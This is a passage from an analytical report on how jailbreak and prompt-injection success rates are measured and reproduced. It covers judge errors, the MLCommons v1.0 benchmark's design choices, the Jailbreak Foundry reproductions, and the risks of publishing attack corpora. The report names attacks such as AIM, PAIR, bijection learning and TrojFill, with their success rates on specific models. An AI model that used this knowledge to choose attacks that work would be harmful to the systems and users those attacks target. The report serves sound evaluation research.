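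The judge is another source of invalid results. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For one response per request, the expected result is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two systems with the same true attack success rate (ASR) can have different measured ASRs even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For one system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the measured ASR is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured ASR is 60%.

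The choice of judge can change which model looks more vulnerable. Researchers who tested one attack on two Claude models found attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target system and each attack.

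Their argument applies to ASRs used for comparisons. A tester who only wants to know whether an attack can work at all needs one real success and doesn't have to estimate a rate.

### MLCommons' judge

MLCommons published its judge's error rates, so the equation for the measured ASR can be applied to its v1.0 benchmark. The judge is a group of language models that looks for refusals, decodes any encoded text, and rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response that condemned parking fraud and then supplied a usable notice would count.

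Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels. Besides wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe responses, it missed 16.4% of the violations, so its TPR was 83.6%. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the measured violation rate would be

0.836α + 0.379(1 − α) = 0.379 + 0.457α

This rate can't be lower than 37.9%, even if every response was safe. But the measured rate under attack was 18.65%, and the most successful category of attacks also stayed below that minimum.

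Testers can normally solve the equation for α to correct a measured rate for the judge's errors. Here the result is absurd:

α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / 0.457 ≈ −0.42

A violation rate of minus 42% is impossible, so at least one of the judge's error rates must have been different in the benchmark run. A change in the rate of missed violations alone wouldn't explain the result. If the judge had still flagged 37.9% of safe responses, it could have produced the measured 18.65% only if more than half of all responses were real violations and it missed practically all of them. The judge therefore almost certainly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample.

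This doesn't make the benchmark's score accurate. A measured rate of 18.65% could come from a nearly perfect judge, or from a poor one whose false alarms made up most of the total. We can't tell which from the labelled sample, so we can't use its error rates to correct the score.

The sample consists of 859 responses, drawn from 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and twelve systems. It doesn't cover two attacks that MLCommons added later. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 responses, and their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two underlying ratings. One person then labelled the remaining 819. Maple and colleagues also used the sample to choose among candidate judges. Choosing the judge that performs best on a sample usually makes its error rates there look too low, so the selection can't explain the high false-alarm rate.

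A more likely explanation is that the sample and the benchmark contained different mixtures of safe responses. A refusal is easier to recognise as safe than an evasive answer, such as a rambling story that never quite delivers the harmful content. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 50% of evasive answers. If refusals make up a quarter of the safe responses and evasive answers make up the rest, the judge's false-alarm rate is about 38%. If refusals make up 85%, the rate is about 8%. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels varied more with the system that produced a response than with the person labelling it, which also suggests that the choice of systems matters.

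Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. The grades depend on a system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system. They expect this division to cancel some of the error that all systems share, but it doesn't cancel the effect of false alarms. Suppose two systems have true violation rates of 10% and 2%, a ratio of 5. If the judge catches every violation and wrongly flags 8% of safe responses from both, the measured rates are 17.2% and 9.8%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

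Correcting the score would require human labels for a random sample of responses from the benchmark run, with enough from each system and attack to estimate separate error rates. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans a redesigned judge and a larger set of human labels, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

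## How do choices made in building a benchmark change the success rate?

Two benchmarks could use the same judge and the same attempt budget and still report very different success rates for the same system. Their makers also choose the attacks, the harmful requests, the settings of each attack and the comparison that turns the results into a score. MLCommons' v1.0 is a good case for studying these choices because it documents most of them. (All its rates below include the judge's errors.)

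### The mix of attacks

An overall attack success rate (ASR) is a weighted average:

overall ASR = Σ *w*ₖ × ASRₖ

ASRₖ is the success rate for attack category *k*, and *w*ₖ is that category's share of the test prompts. In v1.0, role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, and four weaker categories had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues also found a high rate, 32.8%, for "wrappers and schemas", which put the request inside a structured format.

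Suppose a benchmark contains only role-play and the category with a rate of 12.0%. If each supplies half the prompts, the overall rate is

(0.5 × 35.7%) + (0.5 × 12.0%) ≈ 24%

If role-play supplies only a tenth of them, it is

(0.1 × 35.7%) + (0.9 × 12.0%) ≈ 14%

The systems respond to each kind of attack in exactly the same way in both cases.

The actual overall rate in v1.0 was 18.65%, which is closer to the rates for the weaker categories and suggests that they supplied most of the prompts. It averages eleven attacks of about equal size. MLCommons left a twelfth attack out of the results. Including it would have raised the overall rate to about 20.1% if it had worked as well as role-play, or lowered it to 18.1% if its success rate had been 12.0%.

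MLCommons had seen this problem in the benchmark's previous release, v0.5. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, gave every attack equal weight and found that two of them had a large effect on the score while the weakest had almost none. Adding weak attacks therefore made the systems look more resilient. Systems also differed widely in their response to the same attack. All but one of the attacks lowered at least one system's rate of safe responses by more than 30 percentage points, and all but one raised the rate for at least one other system. (The paper's text describes the second result the wrong way round, but its chart defines a positive change as more safe responses.)

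Because systems have different weaknesses, the mix can decide which of two systems looks safer. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a jailbreak prompt popular on a public website, and translation into Zulu. AIM succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and 62% of requests to GPT-4, both now old models. Translation succeeded on 18% and 76%. If a benchmark combined the two attacks and AIM's share was *w*, the overall rates would be

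Vicuna: 0.99*w* + 0.18(1 − *w*)

GPT-4: 0.62*w* + 0.76(1 − *w*)

These are equal when *w* is about 0.61. With less AIM than that, GPT-4 looks more vulnerable, and with more, Vicuna does.

Vicuna's low success rate for Zulu attacks probably reflects its poor command of Zulu more than good safety training. Maple and colleagues note that a system may respond harmlessly to a disguised request because it can't decode the request, while a more capable system can and will comply unless its safety training covers that disguise. A benchmark with many encoding and translation attacks can therefore make weak models look safer.

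Results also depend on how testers combine techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, counts "universal jailbreaks", attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The expert-guided attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, a ratio of only 1.7 to 1. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in either set. These are counts of attacks rather than success rates, but they depend on the choice of attacks in the same way.

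No mix of attack categories is right for every purpose. A company might weight them to match the attacks in its own logs, while someone worried about the worst case would look only at the strongest category. MLCommons publishes category rates only as averages over all eight systems, so readers can reweight the eight-system average but not the score of the system they plan to use.

### The seed requests

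MLCommons chose seed prompts that most systems had handled safely in a screening run. This tends to lower the baseline (the violation rate for plain requests) and leaves more room for an attack to raise it. If the baseline is 2%, an attack can raise the rate by up to 98 points but lower it by at most 2. If the baseline is 40%, an attack can raise the rate by up to 60 points or lower it by up to 40.

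Suppose a system gives harmful responses to 20% of requests under attack, whichever requests the tester uses. One tester chooses requests with a baseline of 2%, the rate of harmful responses without the attack, and reports that the attack added 18 points. Another chooses requests with a baseline of 25% and reports that the attack made the system 5 points safer.

The v1.0 results by hazard look somewhat like this. Each hazard has 24 seeds, and eight systems responded once to each seed, giving 192 plain responses per hazard. The published percentages therefore imply the counts in the second column.

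| Hazard | Violations in 192 plain responses | Baseline | Under attack | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
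| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The rates under attack are fairly similar, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the baselines. Maple and colleagues explain that the hazards with the lowest baselines have the most refusals for an attack to bypass. They also acknowledge that rates with high baselines have less room to rise.

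The same pattern appeared in v0.5, but with different hazards. Hate had the lowest baseline in that release and the largest increase, at 25.71 points. In v1.0 its baseline was among the highest, and the increase was only 4.08 points. A reader who wanted to know which kind of harm jailbreaks unlock most would have got "hate" from one release and "violent crimes" from the next. (The systems and attacks had changed too, so the seeds may not be the only reason.)

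The baselines also come from very few requests. For violent crimes, 1.56% is 3 violations in 192 responses. Even if those responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%.

The responses aren't independent, because eight systems responded to each seed. If a request is ambiguous or only mildly harmful, several systems may answer it for the same reason. All three violations could have come from one such seed, and replacing it could have reduced the baseline to zero. Replacing a seed that every system refused with one that every system answered would have raised the number of violations from 3 to 11 and the baseline to 5.7%.

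A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much information the repeated responses add. If ρ is the correlation between two systems' results on the same seed, then

effective number of responses = 192 / (1 + 7ρ)

If the eight systems' responses to the same request are uncorrelated, the 192 responses count as 192 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 62, and if all eight systems always responded the same way, they would count as only 24. The rate under attack is calculated from many more responses, but they still come from the same 24 requests.

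The violent crime baseline is also surprisingly low given how MLCommons selected the seeds. In the screening run, every seed had drawn at least two unsafe responses from the twelve systems, a rate of at least one in six. At that rate, the 192 responses would have included at least 32 violations. The twelve screening systems may have been less safe than the eight in the final test. Some of the unsafe screening responses may also have been flukes or judge errors that might not recur.

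This matters little for testing whether attacks can overcome refusals, since a request that almost every system refuses is a good test of that. But the baseline then doesn't measure how often these systems help with violent crime in general.

### The settings of each attack

Most published attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of examples in the prompt, and these can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested 36 settings of bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a made-up letter code and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best setting had an ASR of 81%, but the average was 15.9%. The paper expresses the difference as a share of the best result:

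(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80

A value of 0 would mean every setting worked equally well. A value near 1 means the best setting is far from typical.

The average depends on which settings the testers include. Six of the 36 settings had an average ASR of 65.7% and the other 30 averaged 6%, so testing fewer of those 30 would have given a much higher mean. By the paper's definition, the six successful settings left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was still in plain English. Mistral-7B might have answered much of it without any attack.

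The same paper tested nine settings of PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly revises the prompt. The settings allowed different numbers of revisions. On Mistral-7B, the best setting had an ASR of 69%, while the average across all nine was 39.7%. The three settings that allowed the most revisions averaged 59%, so much of the difference came from how many revisions were allowed.

For v1.0, MLCommons kept the attack settings that had worked best on three development models. The resulting ASR is close to the maximum for those models among the settings the team tried, so it is a poor guide to how well an attack works with typical settings. This is a reasonable choice for a security test, since a real attacker would also look for good settings. But settings tuned on one model may work poorly on another, so some of the eight target systems might have been more vulnerable to settings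 the team discarded.

The tuning may also have put Qwen2.5-7B at a disadvantage, since that model was both a development model and a target system. As worked out earlier, if its violation rate was 40%, removing the one attack it helped generate could lower that rate by at most 6 percentage points. A 6-point correction would reduce the average increase by 2 points for the three smaller systems and by 0.75 points for all eight.

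Three more target systems, Gemma 3N, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come from the developers of the other two development models. Similar training might have made the tuned attacks more effective on them as well, but Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still produced fewer violations under attack than at baseline.

### The Resilience Gap

The Resilience Gap is the violation rate under attack minus the baseline. For v1.0 as a whole, it was 18.65 − 11.08 = 7.57 percentage points.

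That average combines two very different groups. The three systems that MLCommons classes as "accessible", meaning that they have no more than 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. For the five larger systems, the overall figure implies an average of about −0.5:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5

GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps.

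The overall gap therefore depends heavily on how many systems of each size the test includes. MLCommons aimed for five of each, but lost two of its ten selected systems when the company hosting them changed its service. With five systems in each group and the same group averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

The two groups' averages are also sensitive to how a single model is classified. MLCommons counts Gemma 4 31B, which is right at the boundary, as large. If it had counted the model as accessible, the accessible group's average would have fallen below 16 points. Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large systems preliminary because they tested so few systems.

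A gap near zero doesn't mean that the attacks had no effect. An attack can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, but it can also do the opposite:

Resilience Gap = share that become unsafe − share that become safe

Suppose a tester sends a system 100 requests, with and without an attack. Under attack, the system complies with 12 requests it had refused and refuses 12 others it had answered. The total it answers is unchanged, so the gap is zero, even though the attack worked on 12 requests. Goel and colleagues say a benchmark like theirs can measure changes in both directions, and they take frequent changes as a sign that a system's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are fairly independent. Counting both kinds of change would also show whether attacks succeeded against the larger systems in v1.0 despite their small gaps.

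### What a negative gap could mean

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for why a jailbreak could make a system appear safer, but say that their results can't distinguish between them. The system may not have understood a disguised request and so given a harmless response. The judge may have failed to decode a disguised response and missed a violation. Or the system may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it, whatever the request was.

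A small gap could also be due to chance. Each system responded once to each of the 264 plain requests. With a baseline of 11%, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points even if the responses are independent, so a gap of −1 or −2 points could easily be noise.

The explanations have different implications for safety. If a system didn't understand the request, a more capable successor might understand it and comply. If it recognised the form of the jailbreak, it may be well protected against familiar attacks but not new ones, and it may refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A failure to understand seems less likely for models as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, but the published results don't rule it out.

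Chu and colleagues report a much larger negative gap. Llama 3 gave successful responses to 39% of their plain requests, but to none of the same requests when they were put in the AIM prompt or encoded in Base64. AIM is in ordinary English, so Llama 3 could presumably read it. Chu and colleagues suggest that models with strong safety training have learned to reject such well-known prompts. Base64 is harder to read, and a model of that size may have failed to decode it.

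Some of those requests weren't harmful, which makes the 39-point gap even harder to interpret. If Llama 3 answered a harmless question asked plainly but refused it when it came with AIM, the refusal would count towards a negative gap without making anybody safer.

Testers could separate these explanations with a few more runs. They could put harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates to see whether a system was reacting to the template, and encode harmless questions to see whether it could read the encoding. People could also check a sample of responses for violations the judge had missed. MLCommons says it may test refusals triggered by the jailbreak separately from refusals triggered by the request.

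### Why the fall since v0.5 doesn't show that models became safer

The Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in v0.5, published in October 2025, and 7.57 points in v1.0, published in 2026. It would be easy to conclude that models had become much better at resisting jailbreaks. But almost every part of the test had changed:

| | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target systems | 39 | 8 |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
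| Hazards | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks in the results | At least 19 | 11 |
| Judge | One language model | A group of language models |
| Violations, plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Violations under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

The change of systems alone could explain the fall. The three smaller systems in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 result, and the larger systems brought the overall figure down. According to MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, none of the 39 systems in that release did better under attack than at baseline, whereas three of the eight in v1.0 did. That could reflect better models, different attacks or a judge that missed different violations. MLCommons kept the v0.5 systems anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether any system was tested in both releases.

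The size of the fall also depends on measuring the effect of the attacks as the difference between the two rates. Attacks roughly doubled the violation rate in v0.5 and multiplied it by about 1.7 in v1.0, so the ratio fell much less than the Resilience Gap did. Both measures are valid, but the gap is sensitive to the lower baseline in v1.0, which may be partly due to the new seeds.

Models may still have improved. To find out, MLCommons could run some of the v0.5 systems through v1.0 and compare them with newer systems on the same seeds, attacks and judge. If the older systems also had much smaller gaps in v1.0 than in v0.5, the change in the test would have caused at least part of the fall.

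## Why do published attack results often fail to reproduce?

Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak succeeds on 80% of requests, and a second team gets 50%. The paper may be wrong, or the second team may have used a different judge, a newer model or slightly different code. The meaning of the gap depends on how much of the original experiment the second team reused.

| Check | What must survive | What a mismatch could mean |
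|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved responses | The requests, the responses, and the judge with its instructions and threshold | An unstable or badly described judge, or a counting mistake |
| Replay the saved prompts | The prompts, the target system and its settings, and the judge | Any of the above, a changed model, different settings, or chance |
| Regenerate the prompts from code | Working code, the seed prompts, any helper models, the target system and the judge | Any of the above, or code that differs from what the first team ran |
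| Reimplement the attack from its paper | A complete description, the target system and the judge | Any of the above, a gap in the description, or the second team's own mistake |

With the methods further down the table, a mismatch is harder to explain, but a match is stronger evidence for the published result. Rescoring can confirm a success rate that came from a bug in the attack code, whereas a team that rewrote the attack from scratch probably wouldn't repeat the bug.

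Rescoring is the easiest check because it needs neither the attack nor the target system, but it requires exact records. Nguyen and colleagues argue that judges must score the same saved responses for a fair comparison, but their own study draws on an earlier thesis that doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. The thesis also gives a formula for the StrongREJECT score that omits rescaling the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. Without that step, the lowest possible score for a response that isn't a refusal is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so every such response would pass the threshold of 0.5. The thesis reports scores between 0 and 1, so its author presumably did rescale the ratings, but anyone who followed the formula literally would get a much higher ASR from the same responses.

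### Missing prompts and broken code

Missing code may be a more common obstacle to reproduction than withheld prompts, the best-known one. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examined research papers that tested ChatGPT, mostly on ordinary tasks. About 91% of them gave their prompts, but only 53% linked to a non-empty repository, and about half did both. Jailbreak researchers have more reason to withhold prompts, so the figures for their papers may differ.

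Published code doesn't always run, either. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by models) from November 2022 to November 2024. (Chu also led the JailbreakRadar study.) Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the example scripts from each repository, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. The published percentages imply these counts:

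| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not run | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No code to run | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Benchmarks | 12 | 6 | 13 | 31 |

The paper's headline figure is that only 39% of the benchmarks (12 of 31) ran without modification. The 31 include seven with no code, and half of the other 24 ran as published. The usual problems were mismatched software library versions and file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer.

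Documentation was also often incomplete or inaccurate. Five of the 31 benchmarks had a flawless installation guide, and 14 had one with errors. Nineteen explained how to use their data. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years in how often the code ran.

These results somewhat overstate how easily the benchmarks run, because the testers knew the field and the study kept the better of their two outcomes. More importantly, "ran" means only that the example scripts worked. The testers didn't check whether the output matched the published results, so some of the 21 working repositories might still fail to reproduce them.

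Papers that introduce new attacks are probably harder to reproduce than benchmarks. Chu and colleagues also collected 382 non-benchmark papers on the same three topics, and only 44% had a public repository, compared with 87% of the benchmarks. Outsiders couldn't regenerate the prompts from code for the other 56% of the non-benchmark papers.

Repairing broken code can also change the experiment. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems after a new version of the library replaced its old commands. One of the two testers rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's guide, and the other wrote extra code to make the old commands work. Two research teams could likewise run different code and both report that they used the same benchmark. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the two repairs led to different success rates, so this is a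 plausible but undemonstrated cause of mismatched results.

### Models that disappear or change

Replaying a prompt requires the model that originally answered it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret the structure of prompts, tested eight model variants in June 2026. A month later, the provider withdrew four of them, so nobody can now run the study as specified. Johnson and Obradovich reported the same problem in 2024. They still had the data and code from their published study but could no longer submit the prompts because OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

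*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that even if a paper gives the exact model version, access date and prompts, its experiments can become impossible to repeat when a company retires the model.

A model can also change while keeping its name. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that providers add system prompts and safety filters that users can't see, and update them without notice. This makes a failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak especially hard to interpret, because the original result may have been a fluke or the provider may have fixed the weakness after reading about it.

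Testers can avoid most of these problems by downloading open models and running them on their own computers. Testers who rent access to open models still depend on the host, which is how MLCommons lost two of the ten systems it had selected for v1.0.

### Chance and definitions of success

If a model chooses its words partly at random, two runs of the same test will differ. For two runs on the same *n* requests, where request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ each time, the standard deviation of the difference between the two success rates is

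√(2 × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *n*

If an attack is run twice on 50 requests that each succeed half the time, the difference between the two attack success rates (ASRs) has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a gap of nearly 20 points could be chance. If 25 of the requests always succeed and the other 25 never do, the average is also 50%, but the two runs will agree exactly. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a single published ASR, but they could if the original test were repeated a few times.

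Maple and colleagues report that when MLCommons adapted published attacks for its v1.0 benchmark, it couldn't reproduce some of the published success rates. They first blame differences between judges and between definitions of success, which range from the model not explicitly refusing to the attack achieving its harmful aim. They also note that some of the attacks are several years old and that newer models may be less susceptible. Finally, attacks tuned to one model often don't transfer well to others.

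These explanations are reasonable, but the last two describe a different test rather than a failed reproduction. An attack that worked on 80% of requests to a 2023 model can fail completely on a 2026 model even if the original result was correct. MLCommons keeps its choice of attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to which attack.

### Jailbreak Foundry

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tried to reproduce jailbreaks on a much larger scale. Their system turns a paper into a program that can run alongside other attacks, in about 28 minutes on average and without human help. It works in six steps:

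1. The system converts the paper to plain text and looks for the original team's code.
2. One language model, the planner, writes a specification with the attack's steps, templates, settings and defaults.
3. Another model, the coder, writes the attack in a shared format and tests that it runs.
4. A third model, the auditor, compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder has to revise it. This continues until the auditor accepts the code or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.
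5. The system runs the attack with the paper's own requests, target model and judge, as far as possible, and compares the success rates.
6. If the new rate is more than 10 percentage points too low, another AI agent looks for the cause and makes one attempt at a repair. The system keeps the repaired version if its rate is no lower.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks (26 if variants of the same method count once). They had the original code for 22 and only the paper for the other eight. On average, the reproduced success rate was 0.26 points higher than the published one.

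That average makes the reproductions look more accurate than they were, because positive and negative errors cancel out. Ignoring sign, the average error was about 6 points. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of their published rates and six missed by more than 10, with errors ranging from −16 to +20.

The repair step also biases success rates upward, because only attacks whose rates came out too low were repaired. Repairs raised the success rates of six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the average of all 30. Without repairs, the average error would still have been small, at about −1.5 points, but not as close to zero as +0.26.

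Papers can also omit details that an attack depends on. Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks twice, once with the original code available and once from the paper alone. Having the code raised the success rate by roughly 20 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for GTA, an attack based on game-theory scenarios. The version built with the code matched the published rate of 100%, while the version built from the paper alone reached about 51%. A team without the code could have concluded that the published result was badly exaggerated, when in fact the paper had left out details such as default settings and retry rules.

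### Does a matching rate prove that the copy is faithful?

Fang and colleagues audited four of their reproductions by hand against the original code. They scored each one from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, including the order of steps, the prompts, the settings and the stopping rule.

| Attack | Published ASR | Reproduced ASR | Difference, in points | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 | 16/16 |
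| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −9.5 | 15/16 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | 13/16 |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 87.0% | +4.9 | 12/16 |

(The paper prints −6.3 for TrojFill, but this doesn't match its own two rates. The overall average of +0.26 fits −9.5.)

DeepInception, the layered-fiction attack, was the easiest to copy because it uses fixed templates. Apart from two grammar corrections, the reproduction has the same wording and default settings as the original.

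ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. The original picks a random temperature for each model call, while the copy always uses 0.5. The audit found this and some differences in bookkeeping, but nothing that clearly explains a rise of 13.5 points.

The TrojFill attack disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. A reproduction used almost identical prompts and logic but had a lower success rate than the original. Fang and colleagues suggest that the software connecting the attack to the model was responsible, mainly because they found nothing wrong with the attack code. They haven't tested this explanation.

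A faithful copy can therefore miss the published rate by a wide margin, and an unfaithful copy can match it. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReNeLLM with their full system, the copy's success rate was 72.4%, compared with the published 58.9%. The rate was 56% when they removed the auditor, which checks the copy's fidelity, and 58% when they removed the planner.

Very high success rates are even less informative about whether a reproduction is correct. GTA still reached 94% without the planner and 98% without the auditor, so a reimplementation with significant errors could come close to the published 100%.

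The largest positive error, +20 points, was for the SATA-MLM attack. Fang and colleagues attribute it to stronger retries and a more consistent focus on the main word that the attack hides. If they are right, the reproduction improved the attack rather than copying it faithfully. Their auditor is supposed to reject undocumented changes that alter an attack's behaviour, so either the change was documented or the auditor missed it.

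A better test would compare results request by request. Two unrelated attacks that each succeed on 42% of requests have identical success rates, but if their successes are independent, they give the same result on only

0.42² + 0.58² ≈ 51%

of the requests. Fang and colleagues did a small comparison of this kind for an attack that rewords requests as questions about the past. The original and the copy succeeded on the same two of three requests and failed on the third after 20 attempts. For another attack, they checked 50 generated prompts, and all had the intended structure. In the slides for their conference talk, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't amount to an exhaustive proof for all 30 attacks.

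### The same attacks on other models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate was 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% for GPT-4o, 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, while one succeeded 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. This supports MLCommons' explanation that old attacks may not work on newer models. TAP, which searches through many versions of a prompt, succeeded 86% of the time when reproduced on GPT-4o but 0% on GPT-5.1.

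Standardising the judge and requests makes the models easier to compare, but the attacks kept their own attempt budgets, so any ranking of attacks is less reliable. Groups of attacks can also be misleading. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent versions of a prompt averaged 50.9%, while attacks that learn from the model's responses averaged 26.8%. But two of the five attacks in the first group are variants of a single method, JAIL-CON, with rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average

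(5 × 50.9 − 94 − 90) / 3 ≈ 23.5%

which is slightly below the average for attacks that learn from responses.

### What publishing the prompts would fix

Publishing an attack's prompts lets others replay them, and for an attack with fixed templates, like DeepInception, it leaves little doubt about what the attack was. It helps less when the attack revises each prompt based on the model's last response. Replaying those saved prompts on a different model tests only whether they transfer. Reproducing the attack itself also requires the code and the helper model that wrote the revisions.

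Prompts alone are also not enough to reproduce a result if the provider has retired the model or changed it without notice, or if the paper doesn't say what counted as a success. For a retired model, saved responses are more useful than prompts because anyone can score them again with a better judge, although rescoring can't show that the attack would work a second time.

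## What harm can a published attack corpus do?

Publishing an attack corpus helps other researchers reproduce results, but it can do two kinds of harm. Attackers can use the prompts against real systems, and developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, so that the benchmark no longer measures how well those models resist attacks. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, publishing old prompts that every current system refuses doesn't help attackers, but the corpus still loses its value as a test if developers train on it.

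### Would the prompts help attackers?

Maple and colleagues keep MLCommons' attack set secret partly to avoid spreading techniques that people could use. The argument that publication would help attackers has four premises:

1. The attacks still work.
2. They transfer to systems other than the ones they were written for.
3. Attackers couldn't easily get them elsewhere.
4. Defenders can't fix the weakness in time.

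A large corpus can help an attacker even if most of its entries failed when they were first tried. PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis released, includes the submissions to LLMail-Inject and the SaTML CTF, two competitions in which only about 2% of submissions succeeded. It keeps the organisers' success labels, so an attacker can discard the failures. Even without labels, an attacker who tried 100 submissions, each with an independent 2% chance of working, would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Some of the failures might also work on a system without the defences used in the competitions.

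Attacks become less effective as models change. The jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, for example, were less effective on newer models, but one still worked almost every time on GPT-5.1. An attacker with the whole collection would only have to find that jailbreak.

There is good evidence that jailbreaks can transfer. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, generated jailbreak prompts with published methods, tried them on four small open models, and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. On ten models that had played no part in the selection, those prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average. A random selection from the same candidates managed 53.1%, so testing and sorting made the collection considerably more effective than the methods that produced it. (There were exceptions. The prompts succeeded only 7% of the time on one version of Llama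 3.)

Injections may transfer less easily, because they depend on the user's task and the assistant's tools. For example, an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger fails if the assistant can't send email.

The weakest premise is probably that attackers couldn't get the prompts elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing their code poses no significant risk because code for the attacks they used was already public. MLCommons takes its attacks from existing work too. People with some technical skill can also generate their own prompts. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), two published tools produced 7,132 and 4,282 working injections against one small model.

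A corpus could still save an attacker time and money, particularly if it records which prompts worked on which models. That would matter most to people who couldn't run the tools themselves. Releasing a previously unpublished attack is more serious, because it gives every attacker something new.

Whether defenders can respond in time depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it or add a filter, and all its users get the change. But it has to hear about the attack first, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a reliable way to report attacks. If a developer has released a model's weights for download, it can publish a safer version but can't update the copies that other people already have.

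The risk to open models is a weaker reason to withhold jailbreaks than to withhold injections. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it until it stops refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. With an injection, the attacker and the person running the model are different people. If a small business uses an old open model in its email assistant, an attacker can't retrain that model but can send it an email containing a published injection. The business could add its own filter, but it may not know that it needs one.

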